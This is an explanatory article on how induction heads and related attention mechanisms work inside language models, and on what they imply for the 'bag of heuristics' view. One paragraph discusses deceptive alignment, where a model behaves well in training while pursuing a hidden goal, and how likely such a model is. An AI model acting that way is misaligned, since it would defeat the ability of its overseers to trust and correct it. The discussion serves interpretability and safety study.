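# Induction heads and function vectors: how general are the mechanisms inside language models?

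## What is the heuristic account of language models, and what would count against it?

Induction heads and function vectors are two mechanisms found inside large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. A function vector is a list of numbers inside the model that represents a task, such as "give the opposite", shown by worked examples in a prompt. It can make the model do the same task in another prompt. Research on both belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the field back to attempts in the 1980s to work out what small networks had learned.

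Induction heads and function vectors each serve many tasks, so both feature in a debate about what language models are. One side holds the heuristic account, the view that a model's behaviour comes from many simple, local rules learned from training data. Knowing the parts of a model helps in understanding what such a rule would be and how anyone could find one.

### Inside a transformer

A language model takes text split into tokens (words, parts of words, numbers and punctuation marks) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, an algorithm goes through a vast amount of text and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write a longer passage, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again.

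Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means that they consist of a stack of layers with a particular design. Each position in the text has its own vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and every layer reads it and adds to it:

vector after the layer = vector before + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

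Each layer adds to the output of earlier layers instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use what an early layer wrote unless something cancels it. An experimenter can also add a vector and see how the model's output changes, and much of the evidence about function vectors comes from experiments of this kind.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and the weights sum to one. The head then takes the weighted average of what those positions hold, applies a learned transformation and adds the result to the current position's stream. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons compares the stream with a stored pattern and adds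 a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the pattern is present. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced prompts such as "226 − 68 =" through four models, describing Meta's Llama3-8B in most detail. A few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operator to the final position, the "=" sign. There, the MLP layers from the middle of the stack onward raise the logit of 158. The researchers could read the answer reliably from the vector at that position only from layer 16 on.

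A set of components that together produce a behaviour in this way is a circuit. Circuits are clearest in models that developers train to have them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that specially trained sparse models contained small circuits that were enough to perform simple behaviours. Shi et al. (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether six circuits from the literature preserve the behaviour, localise it and contain nothing superfluous. Circuits hard-coded into a model came close to the ideal, but those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees, so a published circuit is best treated as an approximation.

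The most important ability here is in-context learning, which means performing a task using information in the prompt. For example, given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model will continue with "slow", even though the prompt doesn't state the task and the model's weights don't change. Prompts with worked examples are called few-shot, and prompts with none are called zero-shot. In-context learning is hard to reconcile with the view that a model is a store of rules about its training data, because the examples in a prompt can define a task that the training data never contained.

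### Ablation and activation patching

A component may be busy during a task without the task depending on it. Researchers therefore interfere with the model and measure what happens.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, often by replacing its output with its average over many prompts. Setting the output to zero is cruder, because training never exposed the later layers to a residual stream missing that output. If performance drops, the task depended on what the component was adding. But ablation can miss a component's role, because networks often contain redundant components. When a second component does the same job, removing the first may change little.

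Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another. Nikankin and colleagues would run a model on a prompt such as "21 + 17 =", with the answer 38, and store the output of every attention head and MLP layer. They then ran it on "226 − 68 =" and swapped in one stored output at a time. If a swap makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component carries information that decides the answer. Their score averages the two relative changes, with P for the probability before the swap and P* for the probability after it:

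E = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

As a made-up example, suppose one swap raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 3% and cuts the probability of 158 from 80% to 40%. The first term is 2, the second is 1, and E is 1.5. A component that doesn't affect the answer scores about zero.

The same study used ablation to check the circuit as a whole. The researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages and recorded NL, the correct answer's logit divided by the largest logit. They placed the result on a scale that runs from zero, with every component ablated, to one, the intact model:

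faithfulness = [NL(circuit) − NL(all ablated)] / [NL(whole model) − NL(all ablated)]

The circuit scored 0.96 on average across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

### The account in its own words

Nikankin and colleagues found the best concrete example of a heuristic in this sense inside that circuit. One neuron fires on subtraction prompts whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an operand in a certain range, and some of these pass a feature on to later layers without directly favouring any answer. No single neuron computes 226 − 68, but the small effects of many neurons add up to give 158 the highest logit.

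About 200 neurons per layer, some 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct answers to arithmetic prompts, and the researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to a type of rule that a person can recognise. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. However, they kept only prompts that the model already answered correctly, with numbers short enough to be one token each, and the newest of the models dates from 2024. Long multiplication written out step by step could work differently.

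The general version of the claim appeared in the same month, October 2024, in *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous author Sodium (2024). Sodium defined a heuristic as "a local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from the training data, such as an if-then rule, a lookup or a bit of arithmetic. One example is an MLP layer that, given "Michael Jordan", adds "Professional Basketball Player" to the part of the residual stream that holds occupations. In Sodium's account, each layer contains many heuristics, later layers use their outputs, and networks generalise when they combine heuristics in ways that the training data did not show. Sodium also claimed, with less confidence, that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them is enough to reach artificial general intelligence.

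Two later statements compare language models to lookup tables. One is the title of a post dated 17 March 2026, *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, listed on the forum's page on computation in superposition, *Comp-In-Sup*. A shallow circuit takes few sequential steps. Superposition means packing more features into a vector than it has dimensions, which would let one set of weights hold an enormous number of circuits. The table's entries are small computations that can feed into one another, so it is much more flexible than a table of stored answers.

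*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, a short draft from April 2026, proposes that a model can do the tasks that closely resemble ones it met in training, and no others. This is a theory of behaviour, and the draft makes no claims about components. If the theory is right, rarity should predict failure better for models than for people. In the draft's example, a typical model should lose far more skill than a typical human when moving from chess to "chmess", which is chess with the rules tweaked. A model can still succeed at a rare task if the task splits into common ones, such as multiplying 132 by 832 and then naming the capital of Bolivia. The theory is hard to test as it stands, because unless someone measures similarity independently of success, any success on an odd task can count as proof that something similar was in the data.

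### A strong and a weak reading

These statements do not all commit their holders to the same thing, and much of the disagreement comes from sliding between two readings.

On the strong reading, each rule serves only a small class of inputs, as the neuron for answers between 150 and 180 does. The extreme case is the "Blockhead", a hypothetical machine from the philosopher Ned Block (1981) that imitates intelligence with a huge table of inputs and outputs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to illustrate the deflationary view that models rely on word statistics or, at best, on a wider set of heuristics built on shallow correlations. If the strong reading is right, performance should fall on inputs unlike the training data, and different tasks should mostly depend on different components. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a 2023 essay, objects that people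 who call models "just" lookup tables assume without argument that models cannot generalise, when there is evidence that they can learn general algorithms.

On the weak reading, rules combine, and some of them may be general. Sodium takes this reading in a post that explains generalisation by new combinations of heuristics and allows that a model may search or plan, provided that heuristics implement the search. Very little could refute this reading. Sodium concedes that basically anything can be decomposed into a big enough bag of heuristics, and falls back on the narrower claim that humans will be able to understand the decompositions. Sodium also warns that simple heuristics are easier for researchers to find than complicated structures, so the evidence will favour heuristics whether or not the account is true.

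Part of the disagreement is over what "heuristic" means. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a cue that predicts the model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule. Sodium's definition also includes components that do implement the correct rule, as long as they are simple and local. A small component that follows a fully general rule is therefore a counterexample under the first definition and a confirmation under the second. Induction heads and function vectors can count against the heuristic account only under the first, stronger definition.

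The heuristic account matters for AI safety because it bears on how likely deceptive alignment is. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for actions that serve an internal objective. It is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training because it has another goal and expects good behaviour to serve that goal. Barez and colleagues name deceptive alignment as a failure that behavioural tests alone do not reliably catch, so its likelihood matters. One argument that it is unlikely starts from the heuristic account. A deceptive model would have to hold one goal across very different situations and plan towards it, and it is unclear how a patchwork of narrow rules could do either. If the rules turn out to be broad, the argument loses a premise, though that alone is not evidence of hidden goals. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, whom Sodium quotes, expected heuristics to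 become more and more general but still not separate into an objective, a world model and search.

### Four tests of generality

Behaviour alone is often not enough to distinguish a general mechanism from several narrow ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some models failed when a test removed the usual shortcuts, which seemed to prove that they relied on them, but other researchers found that models whose training data contained shortcuts did not necessarily use them. It is therefore necessary to examine the mechanism itself, and four tests are the most informative about how general it is.

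1. It works on content that never occurred in training. Random tokens are useful here. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens, so a model has almost certainly never met the one an experimenter draws. A rule tied to particular words or phrases should fail on it.

2. It serves many tasks. The arithmetic neurons give a sense of scale: roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator matter for that operator alone, which leaves a fair amount of sharing, but only among four closely related tasks. The question behind *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) is whether such neurons even carry over when the same sum appears in symbols, in words or in code. How much an overlap proves depends on how different the tasks are.

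3. It can be moved to a new context. The experimenter takes an activation from a prompt that demonstrates a task, inserts it into a prompt that does not, and checks whether the model now performs the task. Serving many tasks does not guarantee this, because a component may do its job for a hundred tasks and only ever in prompts with one layout. Transfer also comes in degrees, from a change of wording to a prompt with no examples at all.

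4. It causally matters to performance. Ablating the mechanism should hurt the task, and hurt it more than ablating an equal number of components picked at random. This one says nothing about breadth, and the arithmetic neurons pass it easily while many of them cover only a band of numbers. Its use is to stop the other three from misleading: a head may copy random tokens perfectly in a laboratory prompt and still contribute little when the model does real work.

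A single mechanism that passed all four would refute the claim that every rule in a language model is narrow, but not the more cautious claim that most are.

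## How does an induction head work, and does it copy meanings as well as tokens?

An induction head is an attention head that predicts [B] as the next token in a text of the form [A][B] ... [A], whatever tokens [A] and [B] are. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found and named these heads in two-layer transformers without MLP layers, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters and proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Both groups worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

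### The two-head circuit

One attention head can't follow the rule alone. To score how well two positions match, a head uses only what the residual stream holds at each of them. When the model reaches the second [A], the useful position is the one that holds [B], and it is useful only because an [A] stands just before it. Nothing in the token [B] itself gives that away, so an earlier head has to put the information there. The circuit works in three steps:

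1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the position just before it and copies information about that token forward. The residual stream at [B] now holds [B] itself and also a mark meaning "the token before this one was [A]".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second [A] and a key from the mark at each position. The query matches the key at [B], so most of the head's attention goes there.
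3. The head takes the identity of the token at that position, [B], and adds a vector to the residual stream at the second [A] that raises the logit of [B].

The induction head needs the previous-token head's output, so it has to sit in a later layer, and one-layer transformers have no induction heads.

The mathematics is the same for every attention head. Write x_i for the residual stream at the current position i, and x_j for the stream at a position j that is either i or earlier. The head has four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and d is the length of its query and key vectors:

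score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / [sum of exp(score(i, m)) over all positions m up to i]

output(i) = W_O × [sum over j of weight(i, j) × W_V x_j]

The score is a dot product, which is large when the query and the key point the same way. The softmax in the second line turns the scores into weights.

The QK circuit (W_Q and W_K) determines where a head attends, and the OV circuit (W_V and W_O) determines what it copies from there. Researchers can study each circuit separately because the attention weights don't depend on W_V or W_O. In an induction head, the token [B] has almost no influence on whether the head attends to its position, since the key comes from the information about [A] stored there, but [B] determines nearly all of the output.

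A researcher can also check for copying without running the model. Multiplying the OV matrices by the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the amount by which attending to one token changes the logit of another. A head that copies has large positive numbers on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same. Elhage and colleagues summarised the table by its eigenvalues, which have the same sum as the diagonal and are mostly positive in a copying head. Many heads copy in this sense, and induction heads are the ones that also attend to tokens that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current token.

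### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose a tokenizer splits the surname Okonkwo into "Okon" and "kwo", and the model has read the six tokens of "Ms Okonkwo met Ms Okon". The induction head attends from position 6, and its matching score is 4 where the mark is "Okon" and 0 everywhere else.

| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head | Matching score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
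| 1 | Ms | none | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Okon | Ms | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | kwo | Okon | 4 | 0.92 |
| 4 | met | kwo | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | Ms | met | 0 | 0.02 |
| 6 | Okon | Ms | 0 | 0.02 |

The weight at position 3 is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 5 × e⁰) = 54.6 / 59.6, or about 0.92. Suppose full attention to a token would raise its logit by 3. The logit of "kwo" then rises by 0.92 × 3, or about 2.75, and the others hardly change. Adding 2.75 to a logit multiplies the token's odds by about 16, so if the rest of the model gave "kwo" a probability of 2%, this head would raise it to about 24%.

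In a longer text with 1,000 positions, 999 of them scoring zero, the same score of 4 gets a weight of only 0.05, and the head would need a score of about 9.3 to get back to 0.92. A head in a real model must therefore score matches far above non-matches. The weights must sum to one even when nothing matches, and the induction heads in small models usually put the spare attention on the first token of the text.

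### Finding induction heads by their behaviour

Researchers can identify the circuit from the weights alone in small models without MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues could not do this for their larger models, so they defined an induction head by its behavior, as a head that scores well on two measures when the prompt is a sequence of random tokens that appears twice in a row.

The prefix-matching score measures where the head attends. If the random sequence has n tokens, then the earlier occurrence of the token at position i in the second copy is at position i − n, and the token that followed it is at i − n + 1. The score is the average attention that goes there:

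prefix-matching score = average of weight(i, i − n + 1) over the second copy

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) computed this score with 50 random tokens, repeated once, and averaged it over four random draws. A perfect induction head would score 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.01.

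The copying score measures how much a head raises the logit of the token it attends to, relative to the logits of other tokens. An induction head must score high on both measures, because it has to attend to the right token and also copy it.

The tokens are random because ordinary text gives a head too many other ways to succeed. After "Harry", a head could attend to an earlier "Potter" because the two words often go together in the training data. Olsson and colleagues were worried about heads like this, which attend to any earlier token that would plausibly come next. Among random tokens, no token is a more plausible continuation than any other, so the repetition inside the prompt is the only clue. A head that scores well therefore passes the first of the four tests of generality. However, the scores form a continuum, and Olsson and colleagues allowed that some induction heads may specialise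 in certain kinds of token.

### One name for two things

The term "induction head" now has two meanings. *Some common confusion about induction heads* distinguishes them in an essay by a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The mechanistic definition refers to the second head of the two-head circuit from Elhage and colleagues, while the behavioural definition includes any head that scores well on repeated random tokens, however it does so.

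Other mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues found signs of one in GPT-2, where an earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and copies their position into the current position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. The earlier head changes the induction head's query in this mechanism, rather than its keys as in the two-head circuit. Induction heads can also match longer prefixes, so that they respond more strongly to [X][A][B] ... [X][A] than to a match on [A] alone.

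Researchers have worked out how induction heads operate in toy models, but nobody has traced the heads in large models in the same detail. Confusing the definitions of "induction head" hides this difference. Even if induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, it doesn't follow that researchers understand how those models learn in context. The essay calls it "overly optimistic" to explain a head in layer 28 of a model with ten billion parameters from its behaviour on random tokens. Someone who wants to play down language models can make the opposite mistake by assuming that a head that copies random tokens does nothing else.

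The essay's author suspects that many heads do complicated things with ordinary text and fall back on induction when an experimenter removes every other regularity. For example, to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the smallest version of GPT-2 needs the name that appears only once. Four heads in the circuit for this task are in the top tenth on both induction scores. Two of them copy the name to the output, while the other two feed intermediate heads that affect the name-copying heads. No score on random tokens would have distinguished these two roles. A low score also doesn't prove that a head ignores the context, since the author reports other heads in the same model that score low on the induction measures but depend heavily on distant text.

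### How much the simple story explains

Even in a two-layer model, how well the two-head explanation fits depends on how strict the test is. Olsson and colleagues published a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, who replaced real attention patterns with idealised ones and compared the damage with that from removing the head. A previous-token head that attended only to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the head. An idealised induction head that attended only to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65%, and letting it match two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points.

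Redwood's later experiments, which the essay on common confusions cites, were more demanding. They used causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis about a circuit by replacing everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with the values it would have on an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict as well as before.

The model had two attention layers of eight heads each, and two heads in the second layer behaved as induction heads. The researchers measured loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better, on web text and at tokens after which induction tends to help. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the induction heads received nothing but unrelated text, it rose to 0.213. Each hypothesis got a score for how much of this gap it closed:

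recovered = (0.213 − loss under the hypothesis) / (0.213 − 0.160)

In the simple story, the head's query comes from the current token, its key from the mark left by the previous-token head, and its value from the attended token. The researchers tested these three claims one at a time and then together, and extended the story step by step. Each row of the table adds to the row above it.

| What the induction heads may use | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All three |
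|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple two-head story | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads, with attention patterns taken from an unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Three first-layer heads, treated as always attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| A few exceptions in how the previous-token head attends | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

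In every row, the combined score is close to the product of the three separate scores (for instance, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36), as if the errors in the query, key and value compounded. The value claim was nearly right from the start, and most of what is missing from the simple account concerns where the head attends.

The 35% score is not the share of the head's work that is induction, since the score can be negative or exceed 100%. The broader account that reached 89% still describes matching and copying, but with longer prefixes and more heads contributing. When the Redwood team asked some of the researchers who first described induction heads to guess the low score, they got it roughly right, so they already thought of the simple account as incomplete. The essay's author doesn't know whether to call that account mostly true with details missing or a small part of what is going on.

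The exceptions in the last row of the table have some bearing on the heuristic account. For example, in "I've", where the tokenizer splits the apostrophe into two tokens, the previous-token head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" back to "I". The head also behaves unusually just after "a" or "an" and at full stops. These are local, narrow rules of the kind Sodium describes, but they are part of a circuit whose main rule is fully general.

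### Induction heads differ in what they attend to

The basic rule doesn't specify what to do when [A] has occurred several times. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and looked at a cluster of induction heads in layer 15. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition and another mostly to the first. A third attended about equally to all of them, and a fourth did the same but also attended to the tokens around the one that came next.

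Scrambling the word order in the third repetition made it useless for prediction, and the two heads that normally attended to every repetition almost stopped attending to that one.

The hardest version of the test used three scrambles of the phrase, all made from the same tokens, with three copies of each placed in random order to make nine blocks. Every token occurs in all three scrambles with different successors, so matching on the current token alone doesn't help. Most of the heads still preferred successors from the matching scramble. One of them spread its attention over all the scrambles during the first three blocks and then concentrated it on the right one.

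Saanum and Schulz took this to be learning within the prompt, possibly driven by a prediction-error signal, but token matching may explain much of it. A head that matches the last two or three tokens, as the heads in the causal scrubbing experiments do, would mostly pick the right version, because two scrambles of the same phrase rarely share the same run of tokens. In the early blocks, there may also be no earlier copy of the right version to attend to. The short study covers a few heads in one small model and reports attention patterns without ablations, so it doesn't show how much these preferences affect the model's predictions.

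### From copying tokens to copying words

So far, the head only matches and repeats literal tokens. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the same heads also complete patterns by similarity. If [A*][B*] appeared earlier in the text and the current token [A] resembles [A*], such a head would predict a [B] that resembles [B*]. For example, if [A] and [A*] are the same word in English and French, the head would translate.

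Olsson and colleagues supported this with examples from their 13-billion-parameter model. One head in layer 7 had a prefix-matching score of 0.85. When a sentence was repeated in another language, this head attended to the word whose translation came next, even where the word order differed. Its copying score was only 0.20, and its direct effect on the logits was inconsistent, perhaps because later layers have to process its output first. Another head scored 0.94 on prefix matching and 0.69 on copying. They tested it on lines that paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, each followed by a number for the type of pair. At "January bird" it attended mainly to the line "April fish", which is also a month and an animal, and gave little attention to "grey bird". Across similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions, compared with the roughly 25% expected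 if its attention didn't depend on which of the four types a line belonged to.

The suggested explanation is attractive because it needs no new mechanism. The QK circuit compares whatever information the residual stream holds. If earlier layers have written a word's meaning into the stream, an induction head that reads this part of the stream will match meanings. Literal copying is then the special case of translating English into English. But the evidence comes from hand-picked heads, with no ablations in the large models.

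In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) report ablations suggesting that mostly different heads copy tokens and words. They borrowed the idea of two routes from the psychology of reading. People can sound out a word letter by letter or recognise it whole, and a brain injury can damage one route and spare the other. One patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot", keeping the word's approximate meaning but losing its sound and spelling.

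To find the heads for whole words they used the fact that tokenizers split rare words. Take "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt is a run of random tokens, then "waxwing", then a line break, then the same random tokens again and a final "w". A corrupted version of the prompt has different random tokens in its first half, so it contains nothing to copy. The researchers patched one head's output from the intact prompt into the corrupted one, at the position just before the final "w", and measured how much more likely "ax" became one position later. A head that copies only the next token would promote "w" and have no effect on "ax". A head that raises the probability of "ax" probably carries the whole word:

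concept copying score = average over words of [ P(second token, with the patch) − P(second token, corrupted prompt) ]

token copying score = average over random sequences of [ P(first token, with the patch) − P(first token, corrupted prompt) ]

The concept score was measured on 1,024 names and other phrases, and both it and the token score were computed for every head in four open models: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Few heads ranked high on both. The scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads attended to "ane", the end of the word, where models tend to store the whole word's meaning.

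Individual heads had small effects. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by only about 0.001, and even that was ten times the effect of the next strongest head. A reader could reasonably doubt that effects this small matter, so ablating whole groups of heads is the more important experiment.

For this the researchers gave the models lists of ten words followed by a parallel list to complete, with 1,024 prompts for each task. The second list could be an English translation of the first, its synonyms, its antonyms, the same words in capitals or an exact copy. In the nonsense version, both lists consisted of the same random tokens. They then ranked the heads by each score, replaced the outputs of the top heads with averages from random documents and removed more and more of them. In Llama-2-7b, Feucht and colleagues found the following:

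| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | fails | unaffected |
| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |
| Translation | unaffected | drops sharply |
| Synonyms and antonyms | unaffected | drops sharply |

Each set of heads is necessary for something the other set can't do, so the results can't be explained by one ablation being more destructive than the other. The model can still copy English words after either ablation because one set of heads is enough, so anyone who ablated the token heads and tested only on English would conclude that those heads do nothing.

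With 32 token heads removed (about 3% of all its heads), Llama-2-7b could no longer repeat a sentence word for word and paraphrased it instead. It changed "in many cases" to "many times" and moved a phrase to another part of the sentence. When asked to copy a short Python loop, Llama-3-8b wrote an equivalent one-line list comprehension.

The separation between token heads and concept heads has limits. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved much like Llama-2-7b, although capitalisation in Llama-3-8b seemed to use both kinds of head. Ablating token heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9b. When the researchers kept only single-token words, the two routes were less distinct, so token heads may help with meaning when a word is a single token. A few heads in Llama-2-7b attended both to the next token and to the end of the next word, and may copy whatever comes next, whether it is a token or a whole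 word. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept heads copied tokens earlier in training.

The information that concept heads carry seems to be independent of language. Feucht and colleagues recorded the concept heads' outputs on a prompt that translates the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, then patched them into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama-2-7b answered with the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest with the top 80 concept heads. Patching FV heads, which carry the demonstrated task, from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one changed the output language to English but left the meaning the same. Feucht and colleagues also combined the concept heads' OV matrices into a "concept lens" that can be applied to any vector in the residual stream. Applied to the last token of "cardinals", it brings out sport, Catholicism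 or birds, depending on the prompt.

Copying does extend to meanings, at least for words and names. The study didn't test whether concept heads can also copy an argument or a plan. Concept heads are less general than token heads in one way, because they need the model to have already learned the word, while a token head works on any sequence.

### Induction over roles

Some rules are more abstract than word meanings. In "lamp river lamp, stone cup stone, grass bell", the next word should be "grass", because each group follows the pattern ABA. Neither literal matching nor word meaning helps, since "grass" and "bell" don't appear in the earlier groups and are unrelated to lamps. A model has to represent the role each token plays in the pattern.

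Yang and colleagues studied this task in Llama3-70B, with rules of the form ABA or ABB and tokens picked at random from the model's English vocabulary. After two complete examples the model finished the third correctly 95% of the time. They proposed that it does so in three stages:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work out the role of the last token in each example. They attend from the third token to whichever earlier token it repeats and pass on the position of that token, with little about its identity.
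2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, predict which role comes next, by induction over roles instead of tokens.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token that has this role in the unfinished example and raise its logit.

The central experiment separates a token's role from its identity. In "lamp river lamp" the last word has role A, and in "river lamp lamp" the same word in the same place has role B. The researchers ran the model on prompts of both kinds and patched activations from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If a head's output at that position carries the role, the model should now finish "grass bell" with "bell". The score was the change in the difference between two logits:

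score = [logit(bell) − logit(grass)] with the patch − [logit(bell) − logit(grass)] without it

A fairly small set of heads had large scores, in the layers and at the positions that the proposal predicted, and their attention patterns also fitted it. Ablating the top heads of any of the three types quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers instead ablated low-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same effect. The patching and ablation scores come from only 20 prompts each, on one task in one model.

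Symbolic induction heads are mostly different from the heads that copy random tokens, at least for this task, which agrees with the separation that Feucht and colleagues found. Across all the heads in the model, the score for symbolic induction correlated at only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score, but at 0.82 with the measure that identifies FV heads. Yang and colleagues therefore concluded that symbolic induction heads and FV heads are essentially the same. The word "induction" thus covers at least three groups of heads, which work on tokens, words and roles. These groups share a pattern of computation but only some of their components.

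Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across prompts. Outputs for the same role were similar whatever the token, but they still carried some information about the token, so the roles are not perfectly abstract. The researchers suggest that this could explain why models reason better about some subjects than others when the logic is the same.

A follow-up shows that a model can follow the same rule without symbolic induction heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences, with one example before the unfinished one. Three heads in the first layer worked as symbol abstraction heads. To apply the rule, the models stored the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate parts of the residual stream and rotated them, depending on whether the rule was ABA or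 ABB, so that the right one ended up where the output layers read it.

High accuracy does not show that a model represents roles. Li and Webb tested for role representations by computing the average difference between the residual stream at the third token of ABA and ABB examples, adding or subtracting it in a test prompt, and counting how often the model switched to the answer that the opposite rule would give. This flip rate was 98% when any token could play either role in training, but close to zero when every token always played the same role, although accuracy on similar test prompts stayed near its maximum. Models trained with fixed roles and a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when the researchers swapped the tokens' roles, while models with larger vocabularies handled the swap.

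The same architecture could learn either a general rule or a list of which tokens play which part, depending on how varied its training data was. With 100 tokens, the flip rate was 5% with two rules and 95% with ten. Some of the small-vocabulary models first learned a narrow solution and switched to the general one only after much more training.

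## When and why do induction heads form during training?

Li and Webb deliberately varied their training data, but nobody designs a large language model's data to teach it general rules. Yet Olsson and colleagues found induction heads early in training in language models of every size they tried with at least two layers. How these heads form therefore tests the claim that training finds general mechanisms when they help the model predict its training data. That claim counts against the strong heuristic account.

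### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of their models during training and measured how much each one gained from a longer context. Their measure compares the loss at two places in a text:

in-context learning score = average loss at the 500th token − average loss at the 50th token

The loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, measured in nats. The score is the loss at position 500 minus the loss at position 50. It is negative because later tokens are easier to predict, and its size measures how much the extra text helped. Early in training, the gap between the two losses was below 0.15 nats. It grew to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The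 score includes any help from earlier text, so it covers much more than few-shot learning.

Induction heads formed during the same period of training in which models became much better at using context. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change, and in large models it happened about 1–2% of the way through training. The final gap between loss on early and late tokens in the context was about the same in models of very different sizes, although one might expect larger models to gain more from context. One-layer models, which can't form the two-head circuit, never gained much from context.

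The formation of induction heads shows up even in the training loss, as a small bump where the curve briefly falls more steeply than before or after. The loss averages over so many tokens that the emergence of an ability such as arithmetic would not show up.

The researchers compared the models' predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. The models got much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that appears several times. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had already followed "Mrs" twice in the text. This mistake is good evidence that the models had learned to copy, since learning more English would not explain it.

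### How strong the causal case is

Induction heads and in-context learning could still arrive together because of a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the window may be when a model learns to make its layers work together through the residual stream, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form at once. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so the shared timing is weaker evidence for those models. A constant in-context learning score doesn't show that the mechanism stayed the same. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving during training, so keeping the same lead at the 500th may take additional mechanisms.

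They therefore changed the architecture. The "smeared key" design does the previous-token head's work by mixing each position's key with the key one place back:

new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and deeper models developed it earlier. Barez and colleagues explain that this experiment is more informative than ablating a head in a finished model, because ablation shows only that the model depends on the head, while the smeared key tests whether being able to form the circuit causes in-context learning to develop. But a smeared key would help any mechanism that uses the previous token, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate induction.

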